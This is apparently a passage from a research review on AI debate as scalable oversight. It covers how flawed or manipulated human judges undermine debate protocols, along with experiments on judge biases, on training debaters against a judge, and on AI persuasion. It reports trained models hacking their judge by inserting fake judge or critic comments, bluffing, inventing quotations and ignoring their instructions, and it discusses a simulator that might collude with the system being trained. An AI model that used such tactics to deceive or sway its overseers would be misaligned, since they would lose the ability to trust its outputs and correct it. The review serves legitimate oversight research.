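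Because the debaters predict a percentage, the method tolerates raters who disagree or make random slips, but it does not protect against raters who are misled in the same way. If an alarming summary leads 75% of them to call a sound study flawed, then 75% is the correct prediction. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that these proofs define correctness by human judgments, so they cannot describe a manipulated oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of an oracle that errs on a limited set of questions as an open problem.

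A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), shows how little a judge may have to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a single alleged error. For a computation of about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find the disputed step and three more to check it, which is too little text to contain flattery. But this judge is a fixed program checking a logic gate. A person deciding whether a study is flawed has to read about the study, and whoever writes that description could use it to manipulate them.

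### Ruling out fragile arguments

A dishonest debater can also split a claim into many sub-claims, one of them false, so that neither side can find the false one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a debater who says that a huge number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters may learn from a quick test that the number is not prime, but finding a factor could take more time than either has.

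In their protocol, the second debater only has to assign a probability to each sub-claim. An honest first debater can then be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion cannot change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Three of the authors later found and fixed an error in the main theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) require arguments to be stable. Suppose Alice argues that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 papers on the subject support it. If she says that 66 do, but there is actually no majority, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them. Her critic, Bob, can check one of the 66 at random and catch her at least a quarter of the time. If she says that 50 do, being wrong about just one would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have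 to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rule, Alice loses at once if Bob shows that her argument is this sensitive.

The savings grow when sub-claims have sub-claims of their own. With five levels and a one-in-four chance of success at each, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false claim, so 3,000 debates would expose it about 95% of the time. With 99 sub-claims at each split, checking every branch would take about 9.5 billion questions.

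The rule also rejects some true arguments. In the earlier example, a bridge is safe only if all 20 joints are sound, so one bad joint overturns the conclusion. That makes the argument as sensitive as a 20-part argument can be. An honest debater who relied on this argument would lose unless the designers allowed that much sensitivity. The 2025 protocol has a similar limitation, which its authors accept because it errs on the side of safety.

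Both protocols guard against false sub-claims, but the oracle still answers the last question, and its answer is final. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better on this class of problems.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, apply robustness to the human answers. They use one AI system instead of two, and one of their methods covers procedures whose result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. They suggest achieving this by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Rephrasing would help with the bridge debater's 3% framing, since designers could also ask about a 97% chance of standing, but a majority vote would not remove systematic errors.

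### The assumption of good human input

In UK AISI's safety case sketch, by Marie Buhl and three colleagues, a simulated person usually acts as judge. The assumption of good human input therefore requires both that people make few systematic errors about the world and that the simulation represents people with few systematic errors.

The first part could be based on trial debates. Where nobody knows the answers, Buhl and colleagues would look for biases psychologists already know about, which would miss any unknown ones. They also say it is hard to know how low the error must be. The main threat to the second part is a simulator that deliberately misrepresents human judgment, perhaps colluding with the system being trained. Since the simulator need not be superhuman, Buhl and colleagues hope tests could show it is incapable of this.

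The sketch limits the damage that the remaining errors can do. The research system works in an offline data centre that staff regularly reset, and the argument assumes that every error has the worst possible consequence. This protection works the same whether the judge erred from being misled or from being tired.

A judge who answers only the final small questions would miss some tricks. Buhl and colleagues worry that a debater could define a term differently in different sub-claims. In the bridge case, "safe" might mean "meets the legal standard" in one sub-claim and "will not fall down" in another. Each sub-claim could then be true while the conclusion is false, and the judge could not detect the switch from any single question.

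They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish. One suggestion is to let debaters block types of claim that people are likely to get systematically wrong. That could keep the judge's daughter out of the bridge debate, but someone would have to decide which types to block.

### Letting one debater overwrite the judge

Geoffrey Irving proposed a more general defence in the UK AISI post on systematic human errors. It assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The protocol works as follows:

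1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a classifier, a rule that marks some of the questions the human might face. It may mark at most a fraction ε of them.
3. The debate proceeds as usual towards small questions for the human.
4. If the debate consults the human on a marked question, Bob replaces the human's answer with any answer he likes.
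5. On unmarked questions, the human's answer stands.

If Alice's statement is false, she may try to win by exploiting the human's mistakes. Those mistakes affect at most a fraction ε of questions, so Bob can mark all of them and substitute the correct answers. If her statement is true, Bob can use the same power to substitute false answers. When both have unlimited computing power, Alice therefore wins exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any ε-fraction of questions. The designers don't need to determine whether flattery, fear or illness caused a given error.

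Bob's classifier has to cover every question that might come up, which makes it too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate, named Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to reject each question as it arises. Cliff returns to the same saved state every time, so earlier questions cannot affect later ones. The designers also draw sample questions to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. However, Cliff may need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this. It is also unclear how much of the guarantee holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

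### Which questions the error rate covers

A fraction of questions means little unless we know which distribution the questions come from. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge.

Suppose the designers set ε at 1% and test a judge on a million ordinary questions. The judge gets 5,000 wrong, or 0.5%, so it passes. All 5,000 concern dangers to the judge's own family, a subject on which this judge is always wrong. Because training rewards whatever wins, dishonest debaters learn to steer every debate towards that subject. The same judge then has an error rate of 100% in debates.

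Bob's power to overwrite answers has different effects depending on how the designers count his 1%.

| The 1% applies to | What Bob can mark | If Alice is lying | If Alice is truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Every family question | Bob corrects the judge and she loses | Bob supplies false answers and she loses |
| Questions that debates reach | One family question in 100 | The judge's errors mostly stand and she usually wins | The judge's errors mostly stand and she usually loses |

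Counting ordinary questions blocks Alice's lies, but it also defeats any true claim that depends on a family question. The designers would therefore have to read her loss as "not shown", not as proof that her statement is false. Counting the questions that debates reach fails outright in this example because the judge is wrong on far more than 1% of them.

Irving concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions does not by itself make debate safe. Designers may not know the natural distribution, but they can observe the induced one by watching the trained debaters. Further training can change the induced distribution, so they would have to keep measuring it.

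A question's wording also affects these counts. Few ordinary questions come from an expert persuader, so Bob could mark every manipulatively worded one and still mark only a tiny share of the natural distribution. His classifier would then be a working definition of manipulation that nobody had to write, but designers couldn't rely on it, because Bob gains just as much by marking fair questions that hurt his case.

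### Choosing an error rate without known answers

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions put to the human have no known answers to check against.

Irving suggested two ways to choose ε. When more resources, such as a team with more expertise and time, would produce better answers, and designers know the distribution of questions, they can get some idea of ε by comparing ordinary judges with that team. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the system stops making progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing" but expects to need it for many safety settings.

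The first method reveals only mistakes that the judge makes and the team doesn't. A team of engineers would soon notice that the 3% framing is misleading. But if the judge and every team member were parents, comparing them might not help determine how much weight parents should give their own children. Choosing the team also means choosing a stand-in for the idealized judge. The second method finds the largest ε at which the system is still useful, but the judge's actual error rate could be higher.

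Dai also doubted that many arguments could survive Bob's interference. Dai compared the problem to a debate about whether a particular computer program eventually stops, given an oracle that knows the answer for every program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to that program, so Bob could rewrite all the relevant ones. Alice would then have a very hard time unless she could prove the result herself. Dai wasn't sure how far the analogy applies to human questions, and Irving didn't address it in reply.

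Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thinks a single error rate is too crude. He argues that tiredness tends to produce scattered mistakes, while manipulation may produce "very directed and predictable" ones. Irving's protocol allows for directed errors, because Bob can mark any questions he likes, up to his limit. Dearnaley's point matters more for measurement, because a test with neutrally worded questions could badly underestimate how often the same judge errs when a skilled debater writes them.

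### How the judge should vote

So far the judge has only had to answer small questions. A judge who picks the winner of a debate also needs a voting rule. Abram Demski argued in 2020 that the obvious rule, voting for the side that seems more likely to be right, trains debaters badly.

His example is a debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, before a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. A good debater should split the list in half, state the sum of each half, and invite the opponent to challenge either one. Repeated challenges lead to a pair of numbers that the judge can add.

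Early in training, neither debater is reliable. When one catches the other in a lie, the judge learns little about which total is correct, so a judge who votes honestly barely rewards the catch. Late in training, the debater who answers first is almost always right. A judge who knows this will believe that debater without any supporting argument and dismiss the critic, so the first debater has no incentive to stay honest.

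Demski considered two other rules. In the first, the judge rejects every statement that a debater refutes and accepts the rest, but this rewards whoever speaks last. In the second, the first debater to say something that the judge finds false loses. A debater could then state a total and refuse to explain it, since every further statement gives the opponent another target.

Paul Christiano, who co-invented AI debate, replied that the judge should consider how much time is left. If no time is left, the judge makes a best guess. If time is left and nobody has challenged a statement, the judge assumes that its author could have defended it in that time. Under this rule, a debater who gives reasons beats one who refuses to. If the debaters disagree about a smaller point, they debate that point, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate. Christiano conceded that the open research question is basically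 how much a judge may infer from a statement being defensible.

Others suggested changing the debate's set-up. Assigning each debater a side of a yes-or-no question would stop the judge from assuming that the first speaker is right. Demski agreed that this largely met his concern about honest voting. Another participant defended honest voting and proposed training the debaters on human debates first, so that they would not depend on the judge's verdicts alone.

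This disagreement shows that a verdict's two uses, advising the city and rewarding debaters, can conflict. In the bridge debate, an honest vote for closure rewards the compliment along with the crack measurement, even if the opponent has exposed the compliment as flattery. A vote against the flatterer discourages flattery but gives the city the wrong advice. Designers could ask for an opinion on the bridge and a separate score for conduct, but they would have to define improper conduct in the scoring rules.

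### Limiting what reaches the judge

Rules can protect a flawed judge by excluding moves that would mislead it. One simple rule lets debaters quote a document only if a program confirms that the words appear in it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the judge had to answer questions about a passage without seeing it. Debate could do better than a single adviser in these experiments because it showed the judge evidence from the passage. Checking quotations would protect such a judge from invented evidence, but not from selective quotation, since all thirty facts about the bridge could be exact quotations from the inspector's report.

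Zhang and colleagues go further and count only completed checks as evidence. In their example, an organizer reviews an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. The AI may explain anything it likes, but its explanations don't count toward acceptance. The organizer rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

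More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give the organizer more chances to make a mistake. If the organizer performs each check correctly 98% of the time and the AI always responds properly, the theorem guarantees only a 36% chance that a sound schedule is accepted after 50 checks. Whoever applies the method must supply these reliability figures. The figures must also hold whatever the AI has said, so a compliment that makes the organizer careless could invalidate them even though it never counts as evidence. The method covers only statements that are definitely true or false.

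### Reducing a dispute to one point

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, remove the competition between debaters. Two AI advisers who disagree look for the premise or step that divides them. They discuss it for up to five turns, and on each turn each adviser either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A weaker model then reads the exchange and decides.

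They tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one adviser had started with the right answer. Averages over two pairs of advisers and two weak judges were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Both advisers argue separately | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Better adviser alone | 64.6% |

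Debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random. Collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, but always trusting the better adviser would have done slightly better still. With stronger judges, debate was ahead by about three percentage points.

The collaborative judge almost always deferred to the advisers. They agreed at least 96% of the time, and the judge then accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method therefore depends on the advisers persuading each other of the truth rather than settling on the same mistake, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. With one pair of advisers, judges were only about 38% accurate on the hardest questions, compared with about 57% when the same advisers argued separately.

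The experiment assumes that the advisers mostly follow instructions and reason reliably, and it involves no training. Training both advisers with a reward for the judge's acceptance could teach them to agree on whatever answer is easiest to accept. The inventors of debate feared similar collusion if both debaters were rewarded for honesty. Finding the crux is still useful if the judge then checks it. In the bridge case, the crux might be whether the crack really grew by seven millimetres, which an inspector can measure again. But it might instead be how much the judge's daughter should count, which an inspection can't settle.

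### What counts as an error

For questions with known answers, these designs remove the need to define manipulation, because researchers can count the judge's wrong answers. For other questions, the designers still have to decide much of what counts as proper influence when they choose the settings. Suppose a panel of parents votes to close the bridge and a panel of people without children votes to keep it open, although both accept the same 3% risk. Before the designers can say whether either panel's error rate is below ε, they have to decide which panel was wrong. If they instead ban any mention of family, they settle part of the dispute by choosing which moves to permit.

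The choice of reference distribution also involves values, even for purely factual questions. An error rate counts a mistake about the bridge's paint the same as a mistake about its main girder. Designers who want the girder to count for more have to decide how much more, which depends on how bad they think a collapse would be.

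## Experiments on what moves debate judges

Debate rules that tolerate judge errors work only if the judge makes few enough, so researchers need to know what causes real judges to make them. To measure this, they must first decide which influences on a verdict count as improper. Most choose questions with known answers and count a judge's move to the wrong side as a failure. Another method is to keep the evidence the same, change how one debater presents it, and see whether the verdicts change.

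### The same evidence, presented differently

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) use both methods. They had language models debate who was responsible in four short detective stories with known solutions. In one story, a school's star quarterback vanishes the day before a big game. One debater accuses his mother, who has locked him in a room because she thinks football is dangerous. The other argues that he staged his own disappearance. In each story, the wrong suspect was the innocent character whom readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious.

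The judges read a six-turn debate instead of the story. Each side set out facts, made an accusation and replied to the other, using only facts from the story. For most versions, the researchers rewrote one side's accusation and reply using one of four techniques, each meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. These were anchoring (which exploits people's tendency to stick with the first information they receive), fallacious reasoning, professional-sounding jargon and extra length. Including the four originals, there were 68 debates.

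The side accusing the culprit used each technique in half of the rewritten debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in the other half. Testing both shows whether votes follow the technique whichever side uses it, which they shouldn't do if judges respond only to evidence of guilt. If only the wrong side had used jargon and had won more often as a result, jargon would have looked like a threat to accuracy. The same effect would have raised accuracy and looked like good advocacy if only the right side had used it.

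Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and received a small bonus if they named the culprit. On average, votes shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using a technique (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the two sides were otherwise evenly matched, the side using a technique would get about 59% of the votes.

| Technique | Shift towards the side using it | Change to the content of the argument |
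|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | Placement of earlier information |
| Fallacious reasoning | 7.1 points | None planned |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | None planned |
| Extra length | 11.1 points | One more supporting reason |

No single technique has a statistically significant effect, and there is no evidence that the four effects differ. The study therefore supports a claim about the techniques as a group, but not about jargon or length in particular.

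The arguments also changed in content, not just style. The longer version included an additional reason, and a judge may be right to give a side more credit for another relevant reason. The two techniques that did not change the planned content have the smallest estimated effects, although the differences are well within the noise.

Liu and colleagues also screened the rewritten debates. Six language models judged each one, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rewrites selected because they swayed models, and typical jargon or padding could have a smaller effect. Some of the selected rewrites may simply have been clearer. The selection is still fairly realistic for debate training, which also keeps whatever persuades the judge.

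A more serious limitation is that the opponent never answered the techniques. The researchers rewrote one side's turns but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent's reply addressed the original argument. Debate's inventors expect opponents to expose misleading moves, but the opponents in this study couldn't do so.

After voting, participants in the study said whether either side seemed biased. The 88 who correctly identified the rewritten side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the technique may have protected them, so exposing it might help other judges resist it. But people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have already rejected.

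Speaking order may have mattered about as much as extra length, the technique with the largest estimated effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. However, each story had the same speaking order in every version, so the difference may instead be because two of the stories were harder. Among participants who explained their votes, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the time for the others.

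### Judges who start with an opinion

Other researchers measure whether a whole debate moves judges towards the truth, without isolating the effect of any one technique. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges reach the right answer when the judges could not see the text under discussion, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) study judges who may already hold a false belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to accept a false account of 1970s US policy towards them. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies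 of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison group, a single adviser argued for one statement, which could be the false one.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
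| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for people is statistically significant and encouraging, but it should be interpreted cautiously because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Judges who learned nothing and guessed again would also have improved on average. Pooling the votes of groups of judges after a debate, with more weight for confident members, helped further, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

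The results for models are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Gemma-3-4B fell to about chance, and the changes for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 could be noise. The stronger models had probably already learned many of the facts, so debate could help them only a little.

The researchers also instructed some models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. It may only have been playing the assigned role, because it was told both to speak from that perspective and to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, with its accuracy rising from 3.5% to 20.2% when it had a false belief.

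Model judges also influenced each other through discussion. In panels of seven copies of the same model, outnumbered judges gave up correct answers 16.5% of the time and false ones only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and false ones 27.8% of the time. Agreement among judges can be good evidence when they reason independently, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

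Carro and colleagues measure their results against an answer key that they wrote themselves and did not have experts check. By this standard, a debate works well if it moves judges from the false statement to the true one. The results don't show whether a particular judge changed sides because of the evidence or because one debater sounded more sure.

### Confidence after research

A judge may also start from the AI system's own answer, knowing that the system is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects people's judgment, mostly in settings without a debate.

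In a 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people talking with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. On the factual questions, conversations that ended in a correct answer averaged 4.5 turns by the person, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one, and accuracy was highest when the person asked nothing. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody catches the model in a mistake. The link between shorter conversations and accuracy was absent for questions about long stories that participants had no time to read and no prior knowledge of.

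In the main experiment, 106 people answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, but the researchers told participants only that it was mostly but not always right. Participants spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, and half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. They scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, so they would have done about as well by always accepting GPT-4's answer. A preliminary experiment with a weaker model came closer to a debate by showing some participants an argument for each answer. Those participants scored 73%, while the model alone scored 75%.

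Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer.

It is not always a mistake for a judge to become more confident after finding no contradiction. Suppose research turns up no contradiction 90% of the time when an answer is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. A judge who starts at 75% and finds no contradiction should move up to 79%, even though the answer will sometimes be wrong. But if the judge finds a contradiction, confidence should drop to 50%. The judge's average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 71%.

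In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, so something was probably wrong with how people used their research. Knowing the right answers makes it possible to detect this problem but not its cause, which could be confirmation bias, as the researchers argue, or just too much faith in a layperson's ability to find errors in surgery. Experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions on the questions it got wrong would have helped a non-expert find the right answer. The study also included only 12 such questions, which might have been unusually hard to research.

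### Training against a judge

None of the debaters in these experiments learned from the verdicts, as they would in debate training, where debaters learn to repeat whatever has influenced the judge.

Kenton and colleagues, whose critic learned to win with long critiques, define judge hacking using an answer key. They calculate the correlation between the judge's verdicts and whether the solutions are correct, which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance. They consider the judge hacked if this correlation falls as training continues. This definition doesn't require anyone to decide which sentences in a solution were manipulative.

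Without a critic, the correlation fell steadily. The model that proposed solutions learned to add fake comments from the judge or the critic, and 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. It also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge checked less and less, and its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

These tricks mostly disappeared with a critic whose word count was capped. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. The two-point gain over no critic is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. This stability matters more than the gain because, on questions with no answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

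The critic still picked up bad habits, such as using bold type and capital letters and insisting that the judge had to reject the solution. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to short responses, the critic often bluffed and made up quotations. Giving the solver a turn to reply raised the weakened judge's accuracy a great deal, nearly to the level the stronger judge reached without a reply. The judge went back to examining the mathematics, even though the solver's replies were also full of capitals and accusations.

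Instructions made little difference to what the debaters learned. Critics instructed to be honest brokers and confirm correct solutions learned the same nitpicking as critics instructed to find the strongest case against every solution. Solvers instructed to give wrong answers learned to ignore those instructions because correct solutions won more often. A rule against manipulation in a debater's instructions would therefore probably fail unless the rewards also enforced it, which would require the judge to have some way to recognize violations.

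The cap on length can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues still think that debaters will hack the judge by default without some restriction, and one of their other results suggests why. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them, probably because a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

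A critic trained with the answer key learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when that was its only task, but it made slow progress when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. This matters because debate relies on true arguments being easier to win with. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them.

In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues argue that debate works as intended if the solver's first answer is correct and the solver behaves well, even if the critic lies, because users only ever receive that first answer. By this standard, an influence on the judge is bad only if it makes the solver worse. The standard doesn't require a definition of manipulation, though the researchers admit that the critic's tricks don't inspire confidence.

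The standard requires a way to tell whether the solver has become worse. One proposal for tasks without known answers is to test the results with a more powerful judge that was not used in training. This judge would catch errors that only weaker judges make. But if both judges favored an authoritative tone, a solver that had learned to sound authoritative would pass the test, so designers would need grounds for trusting the stronger judge's preferences.

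### Checking claims instead of repeating them

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether debate gives accurate rewards in the first place, without any training. A stronger model answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The judge can see the whole problem and answer, so the critic can't help by revealing hidden evidence. Software tests and exact solutions determine which answers are actually correct.

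Debate improved the judge's score for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting correct and incorrect answers. For those three pairs, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard only from the model defending its answer. Accepting a wrong answer is the more important error to prevent, because rewarding it teaches the model to give more like it.

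Debate succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Reviewers read samples of the judges' explanations and recorded whether each judge had worked anything out independently. In the successful pairs, judges did so in at least 91% of the debates they decided correctly. In one of the other pairs, the share was 82% when the judge heard from only one side but 31% in debates, where the judge had started summarizing the critic's claims instead of testing them.

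This measure, unlike an error rate, concerns how the judge reached the verdict. It comes close to a small theory of rational influence, in which a debater should persuade the judge by pointing to something the judge then confirms. An observer could look for such checks even when nobody knows the correct answer. But the measure works only for claims the judge can check, such as what a program does on a test case.

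Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further replies changed few verdicts. That result applies to debaters that have not trained against the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the debaters had trained against the judge, and a reply was valuable when the judge was weak. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal extend the comparison to mathematics and report that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability, much as Irving and Askell's threshold picture would predict.

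### Questions without a known answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied debate on questions with no answer key, such as moral dilemmas and whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They judged sincerity against the debaters' own opinions instead of judging honesty against the truth. They asked four models each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. A model counted as arguing insincerely if it defended the view opposite to its own.

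Models won more often when they argued for their own opinions. The researchers take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge, also a language model, usually chose the same side of a question no matter which model defended it, with about 85% agreement across debates. If the judge and the debaters tend to share opinions, debaters will win more often with views they hold even if they argue no better for them.

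A different model then compared arguments from the same debater without knowing which were sincere, and it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. These ratings disagree with the debate results. Without an answer key, researchers can't check whether winning or high ratings went with the truth, and nothing in the experiment shows which measure reflects improper influence.

The models also tended to switch sides when they learned that the judge's character conflicted with their own view. Telling judges what they want to hear is plainly a fault on a question of fact. On a moral question, it could be flattery or a reasonable attempt to start from values the listener holds, and the data don't distinguish between the two.

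Even when an answer key exists, it can be used only to check whether a verdict is correct, not how the debaters obtained it. In the bridge debate, if closing the bridge is right, a vote for closure is scored as correct even if a compliment to the judge secured it. Only a design like Liu and colleagues' would detect the compliment's effect, by having each side use it in turn.

That design doesn't strictly need an answer key, because the 8.6-point shift depends on whether votes went to the side that used a technique, not on the solutions to the mysteries. Designers could therefore test compliments in debates about the bridge without knowing whether it should close. If votes followed the compliment from one side to the other, designers could call that a bias, but only because they had already decided that praise is not a reason to close a bridge.

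The same test could be run with remarks about the judge's daughter. In one version, the debater for closing the bridge mentions that she crosses it every day. In another, the opponent mentions that closing it would double her journey to school. Suppose each remark moves the vote by 8.6 points towards the debater who makes it. A researcher who thinks a parent should judge as an impartial citizen would report a bias, while one who thinks parents may give their own children extra weight would report that judges had responded to a relevant fact. Researchers therefore have to decide whether facts about the daughter count as evidence before they can hold the evidence fixed.

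Results from questions with known answers can still guide designers on questions without them. Jargon that misleads people about a missing quarterback will probably mislead them about a moral question too, and a rule against it would be easy to defend. It is harder to learn about appeals to a judge's daughter this way, because mathematics problems and detective stories don't involve the judge's own family. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to distinguish sound reasoning from merely plausible arguments on subjective questions.

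## Experiments on tailored, emotional and fact-heavy persuasion

A remark about the judge's daughter is an argument tailored to one listener. Persuasion researchers have tested tailoring, emotional appeals and long lists of facts on tens of thousands of people, usually by having one AI system try to change one person's mind. Their results help show whether debate designers could screen out manipulation by its form, for example by banning personal references, frightening language or long lists of facts. Such a rule would be attractive because a program could enforce it without anyone having to decide what the judge should believe.

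### Rational persuasion and manipulation

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) set out a taxonomy that later experimenters have used. They separate persuasion, which people can in principle resist, from coercion and exploitation, and divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Deception, which creates false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation.

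Rational persuasion and manipulation both involve AI outputs that are likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. Rational persuasion does this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade a person's autonomy or the quality or integrity of their decision-making.

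An experiment can measure whether an output is likely to convince people, but most of the other terms involve value judgments. "Relevant", "sound" and "trustworthy" describe evidence that deserves to count, and "exploiting", "subvert" and "degrade" describe influence that makes a decision worse. For example, most people use a mental shortcut and trust an inspector's measurement without checking it. Whether a debater who cites the measurement is exploiting that shortcut depends on whether the inspector deserves the trust.

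El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames clients about their bodies. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen's 2024 review of research on AI persuasion, suggests that there may often be no clear line and gives the selective use of facts as an example.

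### Fitting an argument to the listener

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned each person a side and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. They gave some opponents the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics, and told GPT-4 to use these details to be more convincing.

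With the details, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent's side by 81%, compared with a human opponent who had no details (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without them, its advantage over a human was 22%, which could be noise. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details isolates the effect of tailoring. The original paper reported a significant difference between the two, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 49% increase in the odds, with an interval from −3% to 128%, so the experiment doesn't establish that tailoring helped.

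GPT-4's tailored and untailored arguments were also very similar on the features the researchers measured, which included emotional tone, analytical language and pronoun use. These measures mostly count kinds of words, so they could miss a change in which arguments GPT-4 chose. A filter based on them would have had trouble telling the two versions apart.

A much larger project found that tailoring had a small effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. The researchers tested several ways of tailoring the conversation, including giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on personal data, and selecting the replies most likely to persuade that person. The average conversation moved people's opinions by 9.4 percentage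 points. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

Salvi and colleagues' interval is wide enough to include a very small effect, so the two results may not conflict. But Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than generic ones. Tailoring to someone's personality may work differently from tailoring to their age or stated opinion.

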